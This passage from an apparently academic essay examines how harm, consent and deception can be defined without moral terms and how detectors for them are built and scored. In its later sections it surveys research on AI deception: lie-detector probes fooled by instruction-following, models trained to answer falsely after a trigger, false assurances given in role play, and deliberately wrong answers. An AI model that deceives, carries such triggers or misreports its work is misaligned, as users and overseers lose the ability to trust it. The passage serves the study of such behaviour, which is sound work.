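summed over every outcome o′ that b might have had. Each term multiplies the probability of o′, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. The "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so that possible benefits do not cancel possible harms. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

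The basic account has two well-known problems, which the philosopher Ben Bradley pressed in 2012. The first is pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so Alice has not made him worse off, yet she has surely harmed him. The second problem is that the account counts some failures to benefit as harms. If Alice thinks of giving Bob a set of clubs but decides to keep them, Bob is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but most people would say that Alice merely failed to benefit him.

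Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by limiting the comparison to certain causal paths. They replace O(b) with O(b, p), the outcome b would have had if its effects had travelled only along the paths p while everything else stayed as it actually was. Eve did not steal anything, and with that held fixed, Bob would still have his clubs if Alice had not taken them, so she harmed him.

Under this definition, whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm depends on the default, b. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, the default is that she keeps the clubs, so the harm is zero when she does. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid in advance, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the default depends on whether Alice has an "ethical obligation". Choosing b can therefore require a moral term, even though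 the definition contains none.

Choosing which causal paths to count can also require moral judgment. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The cases have the same causal structure, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the theft. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the theft and including it in the shooting, where they take the total harm to be the "morally relevant harm".

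Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. In their definition, doing a harms a person who ends up with outcome o if there is an alternative act a′ such that:

- H1: U(o) < d.
- H2: doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and U(o) < U(o′).

The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

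- H3: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that a′ would really have led to.

The account of causation behind H2 handles pre-emption by testing whether a′ would have led to o′ with some other facts held as they were. In one example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If that fact is held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack was harmful.

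H3 covers acts that prevent something worse. A driverless car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, because otherwise it would have hit a stationary car and injured the driver more. If d is the driver's utility when uninjured, swerving did harm, but not strict harm. The driver may object that the car should have sounded an alert, and that a good driver could then have avoided both the fence and the other car. If the model includes that third option, and the driver is right about it, the harm was strict. Beckers and colleagues offer the definition as a way to locate the disagreement and do not try to settle who is right.

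Beckers and colleagues treat the default similarly. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. They accept that "reasonable people can disagree" about the default, for example when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain.

Each group gives counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's harm is zero under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that to judge whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment. They also imagine a hacker who steals money from Bob, after which a kind colleague gives Bob the same amount. Bob ends up where he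 started, so if d is his original level, H1 fails and Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the hacker did no harm.

Other critics question whether doctors need these comparisons. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) suggests that "do no harm" may in practice mean giving a "due standard of care", which a doctor can do even when another treatment would have been better for the patient. It also discusses an alternative, interventionist harm, which compares how well people do on average under each treatment. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

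Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that counterfactual comparisons can run in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. This can happen because the comparison counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much. The formula from Richens and colleagues includes the amount, and if the default stays the same, ranking treatments by expected benefit minus expected harm cannot produce a circle. But a rule that treats harm as "yes" or "no" leaves out the amount. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the simple count, defining a harm rate as the share of individuals who do worse under one action than under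 another.

The default is the more pressing problem for the three-concept rule. Suppose a doctor withholds the standard drug from some ward patients, without asking them, to watch the disease run its course. They are harmed compared with patients who get the drug, so the rule returns "wrong". But if the comparison is with patients the doctor leaves alone, they are not harmed, and the rule returns "permissible" unless the doctor also deceived them. Nearly everyone would choose the comparison with patients who get the drug, and the obvious reason is that the doctor owed these patients the drug.

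### Consent

Research ethics normally sets three conditions for consent. The person must have the relevant information, be competent to decide, and decide voluntarily. Much of this can be stated in natural vocabulary, for example that the form listed the risks, the volunteer could repeat them afterwards, and nobody made a threat. The adjectives that set a detector's threshold for each condition are harder to translate.

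The information given to volunteers has to be "adequate". No form can list everything, and too much detail about chemistry would make the risk of a stroke easy to miss. A common standard is what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. If that means what most volunteers ask about, a survey could settle it. But someone who believes volunteers are entitled to know whether the researcher owns shares in the drug's maker would still believe it if the survey showed that hardly anyone asks, and "entitled" is a moral term.

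Psychologists can test how well a patient understands the facts and reasons about them, but someone has to choose the pass mark for competence. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the pass mark should rise with the risk of the decision, because setting it means balancing patients' protection against their freedom to run their own lives. If they are right, the same patient may be competent to agree to a blood test but not to surgery, and setting the pass mark for each requires a moral judgment.

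Consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion and "undue" influence. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research rules, describes undue influence as an offer of an excessive, unwarranted or improper reward. It gives no dollar limit. A regulator could set one, say $500, but would then have to defend it against people who think it exploits the poor and people who think it underpays them.

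Defining coercion raises the problem of the default again. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than the expected course of events would, and Nozick lets "expected" shift between what people predict and what morality requires. When the patient who cannot afford treatment joins a risky trial to get the drug, the trial is an offer that improves her position if the hospital owes her nothing, but "join or go without" is a threat if the hospital already owes her the drug. The threat would be much like the golf-shop clerk demanding a favour before handing over clubs that Bob had paid for.

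People seem to apply something like these conditions even where nobody mentions consent. Agrawal and colleagues found that Moral Machine participants penalised illegal crossing less when a group consisted only of children than when an adult was with them. They suggest this is because children do not knowingly waive their rights. Three of the four differences they predicted on this basis appeared in a new experiment, which gives the idea moderate support. But a machine that could check whether the pedestrians were children may not be able to check whether someone has waived a right.

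One response is to stop looking for a non-moral standard of valid consent. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer proposed in 2010 judging consent by whether the exchange that produced it was fair to both sides. On their view, a researcher may sometimes rely on a volunteer's agreement even though the volunteer misunderstood part of it. This may well be closer to how people think about consent, but a detector for consent would then have to judge fairness.

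### Deception

Deception is easier to define without moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", which is too broad because it covers accidents. If Steffi mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, she has caused a false belief, but many philosophers would deny that she deceived him. The traditional definition therefore adds intention, which still doesn't require any reference to right or wrong. In one version, from Thomas Carson, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

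The definition correctly counts misleading truths as deception, because it does not require the deceiver to say anything false. For example, Pavel might tell Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk, which is true. If Pavel expects Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk, and Trofim does, then Pavel has deceived him. People can also deceive without speaking, such as by wearing a wedding ring or packing a bag.

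There is a formal version, too. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had developed for games. A player S deceives a player T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. A player believes φ if they act as though they had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had they observed that it was false. S intends an effect if S chose one strategy over another in order to get it, and so would be content to switch strategies if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

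In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy's best policy is to attack only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The enemy then does not attack, just as if it had seen that the army was strong, so it counts as falsely believing that the army is strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would rather retreat, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. All three conditions therefore hold. A program can check them, and Sahbane and colleagues used such a check to train players that learned the best honest strategy in two small games.

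The weak army is bluffing, so the formal definition also counts a successful poker bluff as deception, and the bluff is still wrong under "Wrong if D". Carson's account of lying allows the same kind of exception as Ross's implicit promise. On his account, two hardened negotiators who both expect false statements about their "final" price do not lie, because they do not guarantee the truth of what they say. Defining deception in the same way would exempt the poker player, but a detector would then have to decide when people may rely on what others tell them, which is at least partly a moral question.

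Silence raises a similar difficulty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some philosophers count letting someone continue to believe something false as deception. By that definition, the doctor who withholds the standard drug and says nothing would be deceiving patients who assume they are getting it. But a doctor who overhears a patient get the date of a battle wrong and doesn't correct the mistake would also be deceiving that patient. The natural way to exclude the second case is to say that silence deceives only when the silent person owes the other the truth. One can avoid the moral term "owes" by requiring instead that the doctor stay silent in order to keep the patients in error, but this would exclude a doctor who withheld the drug without ever thinking about what the patients believed.

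Researchers who study deception by AI systems have changed its definition in different ways. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention and counts a system's signals as deceptive if they cause false beliefs that lead people to act in ways that benefit the system. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires intention but not success, so a failed attempt counts. These choices matter in the case of the volunteers who take a test drug they were told was a vitamin, because the verdict there depends on D alone.

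| What happens | Carson: intended and successful | *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*: attempted | *AI Deception*: effective and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher calls the drug a vitamin and the volunteer believes it | yes | yes | yes |
| The volunteer sees through the story and takes the drug anyway | no | yes | no |
| A recruiter who honestly thinks it is a vitamin says so, and the volunteer believes it and joins | no | no | yes |

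Dropping intention is practical because it is hard to establish what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) counts a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict what the model does, and adds that it is hard to tell a real change in a model's beliefs from role play. The difference matters because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, people who say false things in jokes, fiction or role play are not lying. Still, all of these disputes concern facts about minds and effects, and two people could settle on any column of the table without agreeing about whether the act was wrong.

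### A test for a smuggled verdict

A definition without moral words may still depend on moral judgment, so the absence of such words from both formulas for harm does not show that either is morally neutral. A better test is whether someone who withholds all opinion on whether the act was wrong can still apply the concept. If they can't, the value assigned to the concept already includes some of the verdict, and a rule that derives the verdict from it is at least partly circular.

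"Harm" passes the test if somebody has already fixed the default against which it is measured. An annotator with no moral view of the doctor who draws spinal fluid can then record that the patients felt pain they would otherwise have avoided. But if the annotator has to set the default by asking what the doctor owed the patients, "harm" fails, because someone who concludes that the doctor owed them the standard drug, and knows that the doctor withheld it, has nearly reached the verdict already.

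"Wrongful harm" fails the test because nobody can apply it without deciding whether the act was wrong. "Agreement" passes, because a clerk could record that the poor patient signed the form whatever the clerk thought of the trial. Whether "valid consent" passes depends on what "valid" means. If it means that the consent met a checklist (risks read, quiz passed, no threats), the clerk can record that too. If it means that the consent makes it acceptable to go ahead, the clerk has to decide whether going ahead was acceptable, so the concept fails.

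A concept can pass and still be partly evaluative. An annotator might judge that a payment was excessive without having a view on whether the trial as a whole was wrong. A rule built on that judgment is not circular, but it is an intra-moral principle rather than a natural-moral one.

Annotators can also pass the test by relying on other people's opinions. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "rude" with "lewd", a word that many people avoid because they reject the sexual morality behind it. Such people may still be able to guess what others would call lewd, without giving their own opinion, by imagining someone else's. McDowell doubted that an outsider who could not even imagine that opinion could apply the word to new cases. So the test should ask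 annotators to point to the facts that settled their answer, as Foot's description of rudeness allows, and not merely to predict what others would say.

For the medical cases, a developer can write definitions that pass. Harm could mean ending up sicker, more disabled or in more pain than under the hospital's usual care without the study. Consent could mean saying yes, without being threatened, after reading a fixed list of risks and repeating them correctly. Deception could follow Carson's definition. The four original cases keep their values under these definitions. But if the poor patient read the list and could repeat it, she now counts as consenting, and the rule permits the trial that injured her. And a hospital that usually leaves its ward patients untreated counts as doing them no harm when it withholds the drug again. A developer who cannot accept these answers can add a condition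 to the rule, perhaps one about poverty, or put the word "owed" back into the definitions.

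## Training the detectors and measuring how well they read the concepts

Once developers have defined their concepts, they need a way to apply the definitions to each case. A careful person could do this for a dozen cases, but thousands call for an automatic detector. The rule's verdicts then depend on how often the detector identifies the concepts correctly.

### Four ways to build a detector

A developer can train a classifier on human labels. Annotators read several thousand case descriptions and mark, say, whether the patient consented. A pretrained language model turns each description into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), and a final layer turns the vector into a score for each label. Training adjusts the model and the final layer until the highest score usually goes to the label the annotators chose. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained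 classifiers of this kind on 35,108 tweets. For each of five moral foundations, the classifier labeled a tweet as expressing the virtue (care, for instance), the vice (harm) or neither. Its F-score averaged 62.6 out of 100.

This method needs many labels, especially for rare concepts, and the classifier learns whatever correlates with the labels in its training text, as the Yale rule did. It can also learn a slightly different concept from the intended one. A tweet can express outrage about harm when nobody got hurt, so a classifier trained on these labels detects talk of harm rather than harm itself. It might miss an injury that a research report describes in neutral language.

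A language model with a written definition in its prompt can do the labelling without further training. This takes only enough human labels to check the answers, and anyone can read the definition. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, wrote an especially detailed prompt for detecting deception in language models' answers. The labelling model must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form and what evidence shows that the deception was deliberate. It must also rule out ten innocent explanations, such as an ordinary mistake. Its labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F-score of 0.92 for deceptive answers, excluding answers that the annotators called unclear.

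The detector's labels depend on the model as well as the prompt. When Asad and colleagues gave the same prompt and the same 600 answers to four models, one pair of models agreed on 90% of the labels and another pair on only 70%. Irrelevant text in the prompt can also sway a model, and Shaw and colleagues found that this happens in easy cases as well as in dilemmas. In scenarios with an obviously better option, unpleasant passages lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing that option by an average of 30 percentage points. But they tested verdicts, and irrelevant text may sway a model less when the question is whether someone signed a form.

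Splitting the question into smaller ones may help. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, one is a "death room", and only one agent knows which. To establish whether that agent deceived the others, three language models each label every message for simple facts, such as which rooms the sender tells others to avoid. A fixed table then combines these labels with the game's records to assign the game a category. The three models' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 games, and the result matched human annotators' classifications 85% of the time on average. A developer could treat consent the same way, by asking separately whether the patient read the risks, whether they repeated them correctly and whether anyone threatened them.

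A linear probe works from the inside of a model. As a language model processes a text, each layer holds a vector for every word or piece of a word, known as the hidden state. The developer collects hidden states from texts with and without the concept and fits a weight to each number in the vector, so that

P(concept applies) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of linear classifier to find their concept activation vectors. Probes are cheap and can work with few labels, but they need access to the model's internals.

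A probe can easily pick up something that merely accompanies the concept in its training examples, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the false answers came from the character and the true ones from an ordinary assistant, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a flat-earther, so a probe could identify them from the instruction alone. When both answers followed that instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

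Many of the probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets, and the probes score two answers: the correct number in round brackets and a wrong number in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on prompts that call for false answers, and it scored 0.98 on the same comparison. A probe for consent would likewise need training cases in which the paperwork doesn't match the consent, such as a signature from a delirious patient or clear spoken agreement with no form.

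A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labels to train. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the features to keep the approximation close while nearly all the z's are zero. One design keeps only the 64 largest of 16,384 z's. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recurring thing in the text, and one of these things may be consent. The developer then compares texts that involve consent with texts that don't, and looks for a feature that is active only in the first group.

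Training an autoencoder takes considerable computing power, and the search can still fail. The model may represent consent through many features instead of one, or the autoencoder may miss it. If the two groups of texts differ in anything besides consent, the feature that separates them may be unrelated to consent.

### How far people agree on the labels

Every detector needs human labels, at least for checking. If two annotators disagree about a tenth of the cases, a detector's average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%, because it has to differ from one of them in each of those cases.

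Raw agreement can be flattering, however. If harm occurs in 5% of cases, two people who each picked 5% of the cases at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For example, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, had two experts label 600 answers from a language model that faced pressure to deceive. The experts agreed on 91.8% of the answers. They judged about half to be deceptive, so chance alone would give about 50%, and κ = (0.918 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.84. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

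Other recent datasets cover related concepts. For *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators marked deceptive moves in the logs of a game with a hidden impostor. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled AI answers to software tasks. *MFTCXplain* (2025) contains social media posts labelled for hate speech and for the moral categories they express, including harm. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and recorded whether a person in each would benefit and which action was preferable.

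| What people labelled | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI answer is deceptive | Cai and colleagues | κ = 0.84 overall, 0.55 in education |
| Deceptive moves in a game | *Lies We Can See* | κ = 0.79 |
| Which kind of honest or deceptive behaviour an agent showed | Casey and colleagues | α = 0.71 |
| Whether an AI answer to a software task is deceptive | *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 90% to 92% (raw) |
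| Whether a post expresses harm | *MFTCXplain* | κ between 0.61 and 0.80 |
| Whether a person benefits | *Moral Safety in LLMs* | κ = 0.92 |
| Which action is preferable | *Moral Safety in LLMs* | κ = 0.32 to 0.36 |

The last two rows are the most encouraging for concept-level rules. The same three people, reading the same dilemmas, agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit but rather poorly about what to do. If harm behaves like benefit, people can agree on whether a rule's conditions are met even when they dispute its verdicts. But these annotators were given a description of the consequences, so they did not have to settle a disputed default, such as whether a ward patient should have received the standard drug.

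The low figure for education comes from answers that might be deliberately vague or suitably simple for a student. A detector for the medical cases would have the same problem when a doctor leaves out a rare side effect to keep an explanation short. Harm can also be difficult to judge. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people how harmful AI-generated images were, and agreement was slightly lower where their comments expressed concern for others or disgust at something impure.

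None of these datasets reports agreement on consent separately. This gap matters for the three-concept rule because consent is probably its hardest condition to define.

Language models can agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other when the labels are fairly clear. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1 reached a kappa of 0.82 against the labels that two annotators settled on, although the annotators rejected 9% of the lies it reported. In *Lies We Can See*, the kappa between people and a model was 0.71, a little below the kappa between two people. Detectors seem to do worst where people also disagree. The image classifier in *MoralCLIP* (2025) agreed with the majority human label moderately well for care (κ = 0.45) and barely better than chance for authority (κ = 0.02), and agreement among the annotators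 followed a similar pattern.

Agreement between labellers also depends on their training. Five people labelled 150 passages for *The Moralization Corpus*, and the experts among them agreed with each other more than the student assistants did. The students' labels were closer than the experts' to those of language models. The experts may have learned a broader definition than the everyday one, so a developer who wants a model to apply a specialist definition of consent cannot assume that the word "consent" in a prompt will convey it.

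Ren and colleagues kept the disagreement between annotators instead of taking the usual majority vote, which discards it. Their tweets come from a corpus published in 2020, in which 23 trained annotators supplied between three and eight sets of labels for each tweet, with low to moderate agreement. They added a layer to the classifier that adjusts its scores for each annotator. The simplest version, which adds three numbers per annotator, one for each label, raised the average F-score from 62.6 to 66.8. A version with a separate set of weights for each annotator reached 72.8.

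Knowing who labelled a tweet helps to predict the label, which would not happen if the disagreements were only careless slips. Some annotators must therefore apply the concepts differently. Part of the gain may come from the topic of the tweets, because certain groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets and an annotator's identity may also give clues about the topic. A developer who finds the same pattern for consent has to choose whose concept the detector should follow, and a developer who uses a majority vote implicitly chooses the majority's.

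### Why deception is hard to label in AI systems

Under Carson's definition, deception requires a belief and an intention as well as a false impression. Investigators can look for evidence of the belief and the intention in a human researcher's emails and notes. Even a complete record of what an AI system wrote may not show whether it had either, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives three reasons why.

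Some behaviour that misleads people is closer to a reflex than a plan. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be aiming to affect what Alice believes. To establish that a model has a strategy, researchers need to change the situation and track how the behaviour changes.

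Role play is another difficulty. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asked whether there had been a breach. The model gave a false assurance, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. A common benchmark would count this as dishonest. In a different test, a smaller Google model was warned that answering a multiple-choice question correctly would help the user build a biological weapon. It often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, so it was hardly trying to deceive them.

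A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and rarely dropped the claim under questioning. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, the claim was false but not a lie.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a convenient definition, but the choice affects the results. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, so their flat-earthers lie by definition. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever produced it. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows about the death room nor uses that knowledge to help the others. By this standard, the informed agent was deceptive in 73% of games, and the model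 Grok 4.6 in all of its games. In 69% of its games, however, Grok only stayed silent or went along with someone else's plan. Under a definition that required a false statement, Grok would not count as deceptive in those games, and neither would the doctor who withholds the standard drug and says nothing.

Asking the model does not fully solve the problem either. Asad and colleagues had models rate how likely their own answers were to be true. Low ratings identified deceptive answers fairly well even when nobody had asked for a falsehood, with an AUROC of up to 0.89. But another language model supplied the labels in that test. And some models trained to answer falsely after a trigger, such as an informal greeting, rated their false answers as likely to be true.

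### Moral content or the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues, who traced apparently moral features to the word "morally", also tested how models produce moral verdicts and whether they can tell moral matters from others. They wrote three groups of paired short phrases, with only a few words differing within each pair. The first group concerns morality, and one of its pairs contrasts comforting a crying child at the playground with mocking the child. The second involves other standards, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. The third describes good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct.

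Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four chose the intended version as better and at least four identified the intended type of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms and 40 were descriptive. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better (α = 0.977) and less on which standard applied (α = 0.738).

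Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase twice, once with the phrase ending in "is morally" and once with it ending in "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". The difference between the two versions' scores measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

To find the parts responsible, Liga and colleagues looked at attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the worse version of a pair with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, so raw effects would have made most of the network look moral. They therefore gave each head h a share of the total effect on each pair i:

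shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|,

where eᵢₕ is the change from copying head h and the sum covers all the heads.

In each model, the researchers picked ten attention heads that had seemed specific to morality on an earlier set of phrases. On the new pairs, these heads served other norms equally. Their share for moral pairs, divided by their share for other norms, averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The models still needed these heads for moral judgment. On 400 moral scenarios from an existing benchmark, disabling them removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But disabling them weakened judgments about tents and table manners at least as much as judgments about mocking children.

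The features that tracked the word "morally" came from sparse autoencoders. On descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", such as one about a harvest, they were 70% to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Removing the word from the moral phrases reduced the features' activity to between 1% and 33% of its original level. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" instead restored little of that activity, so the word's position mattered too.

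Yet the models could identify which kind of standard applied. Given five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they ranked words for the annotators' standard above words for the other four in 81% to 92% of cases, where guessing would give 20%. Topic alone does not explain this, because a linear classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of comparisons where both versions shared a topic. In one such comparison, somebody drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one version and their own in the other, so little changes except who bears the risk.

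This is fairly good news for someone building a detector, because the information is in the hidden states and a simple probe can find it. The poor features are not evidence against this, since the autoencoders captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. The study also suggests a safeguard for finding a consent feature: comparing consent with something similar, such as obedience, and varying the word "consent" separately from whether anyone actually consented.

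But a successful probe does not show that the model bases its verdict on the concept. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, even though those heads treated all standards alike, and it did just as well with ten random heads. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction in the hidden state that carried information about the moral standard, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models they tested. A rule built on probes could therefore match a model's verdicts without following the process that produces them.

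The study also doesn't show how well a probe would detect consent. Some of the moral pairs concern harm, honesty or consent, but the main results cover the moral pairs as a group. The annotators also removed the pairs whose standard was disputed. It is much easier to recognise that mocking a child is a moral matter than to judge whether a poor patient's signature counts as consent.

### How detector errors reach the verdict

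Suppose that each of the three detectors is right 94% of the time and that their errors are independent. For deception, at least, 94% is realistic, since it is how often the best model in *SWE-DeceptionBench* matched the final human labels. Now take the volunteers who knowingly agree to a drug that causes nausea, a case with harm, consent and no deception. The rule wrongly condemns it if the detectors report deception, or if they report harm but miss the consent. The chance of the right verdict is

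0.94 × (1 − 0.94 × 0.06) ≈ 0.887,

or about 89%. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

| Case | Correct verdict | Chance that the rule returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed volunteers take a drug that causes nausea | permissible | 88.7% |
| A doctor draws spinal fluid without asking | wrong | 89.1% |
| A laboratory counts blood types in anonymous samples | permissible | 88.7% |
| Volunteers take a drug they think is a vitamin | wrong | 94.0% |

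The verdict is most reliable in the vitamin case because deception settles it, so errors about harm and consent hardly matter. In every case, the chance that all three detectors are right is only 83% (0.94³), so some correct verdicts rest on misread concepts. In the nausea case, for example, missing the harm still leads to "permissible". A perfect harm detector would lower the chance of the right verdict there from 88.7% to 88.4%, because a missed harm could no longer make up for missed consent. Testing only the verdicts would therefore be a poor test of the detectors.

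Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing case description can mislead all three detectors at once. But in the nausea case, the chance of the right verdict stays between 88% and 94% no matter how the errors overlap.

The frequency of each concept can matter more. If 50 cases in 1,000 involve deception, a detector that is right on 94% of the cases with deception and 94% of those without it will catch 47 of the 50 and wrongly flag 57 of the other 950. More than half of the cases the rule condemns for deception would involve none.

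The 94% is also an average, and detectors probably do much worse on cases people find hard. The experts in Cai and colleagues' study agreed about educational answers 78% of the time. If the deception detector were right only that often, the rule would give the right verdict in the nausea case about 74% of the time.

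## Fitting rules over the concepts and reading what they say

Suppose the invented collection holds 1,000 medical research cases. A careful reader has recorded whether each involved harm, consent and deception, and someone else has judged whether the act was wrong. The developer needs a rule f that turns the three recorded values into the verdict.

| Harm | Consent | Deception | Cases | Judged wrong | Rule's verdict | Exceptions |
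|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 80 | 24 | permissible | 24 |
| no | no | yes | 40 | 38 | wrong | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 400 | 8 | permissible | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | 60 | 51 | wrong | 9 |
| yes | no | no | 120 | 117 | wrong | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | 60 | wrong | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 200 | 20 | permissible | 20 |
| yes | yes | yes | 40 | 38 | wrong | 2 |

The rule "Wrong if D, or if H and not C" agrees with 932 of the 1,000 verdicts, whereas a program that always answered "permissible" would agree with 644. No rule over these three concepts can exceed 93.2% on these cases, because a rule must give every case in a row the same verdict, and this one already gives the majority verdict in each row. If the verdicts came from a trained classifier instead of a person, the same figure would measure the rule's fidelity to the classifier.

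### Three ways to fit the rule

In most concept bottleneck models, as *AnyBottle* (2026) notes, f is a simple and often linear formula, which means that it adds up weighted concept values. For the medical cases it would be

P(wrong) = σ(b + w₁H + w₂C + w₃D),

where H, C and D are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and σ again turns the total into a probability. Logistic regression, the standard method, picks the four numbers that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For this table they are about b = −0.5, w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −4.2 and w₃ = 6.1. Volunteers who knowingly take a drug that causes nausea get a total of −0.5 + 2.8 − 4.2 = −1.9, which means a 13% chance of "wrong". Volunteers who take a test drug they think is a vitamin get −0.5 − 4.2 + 6.1 = 1.4, or 80%. With a cut-off at 50%, the formula gives the same verdict as the rule in all eight rows.

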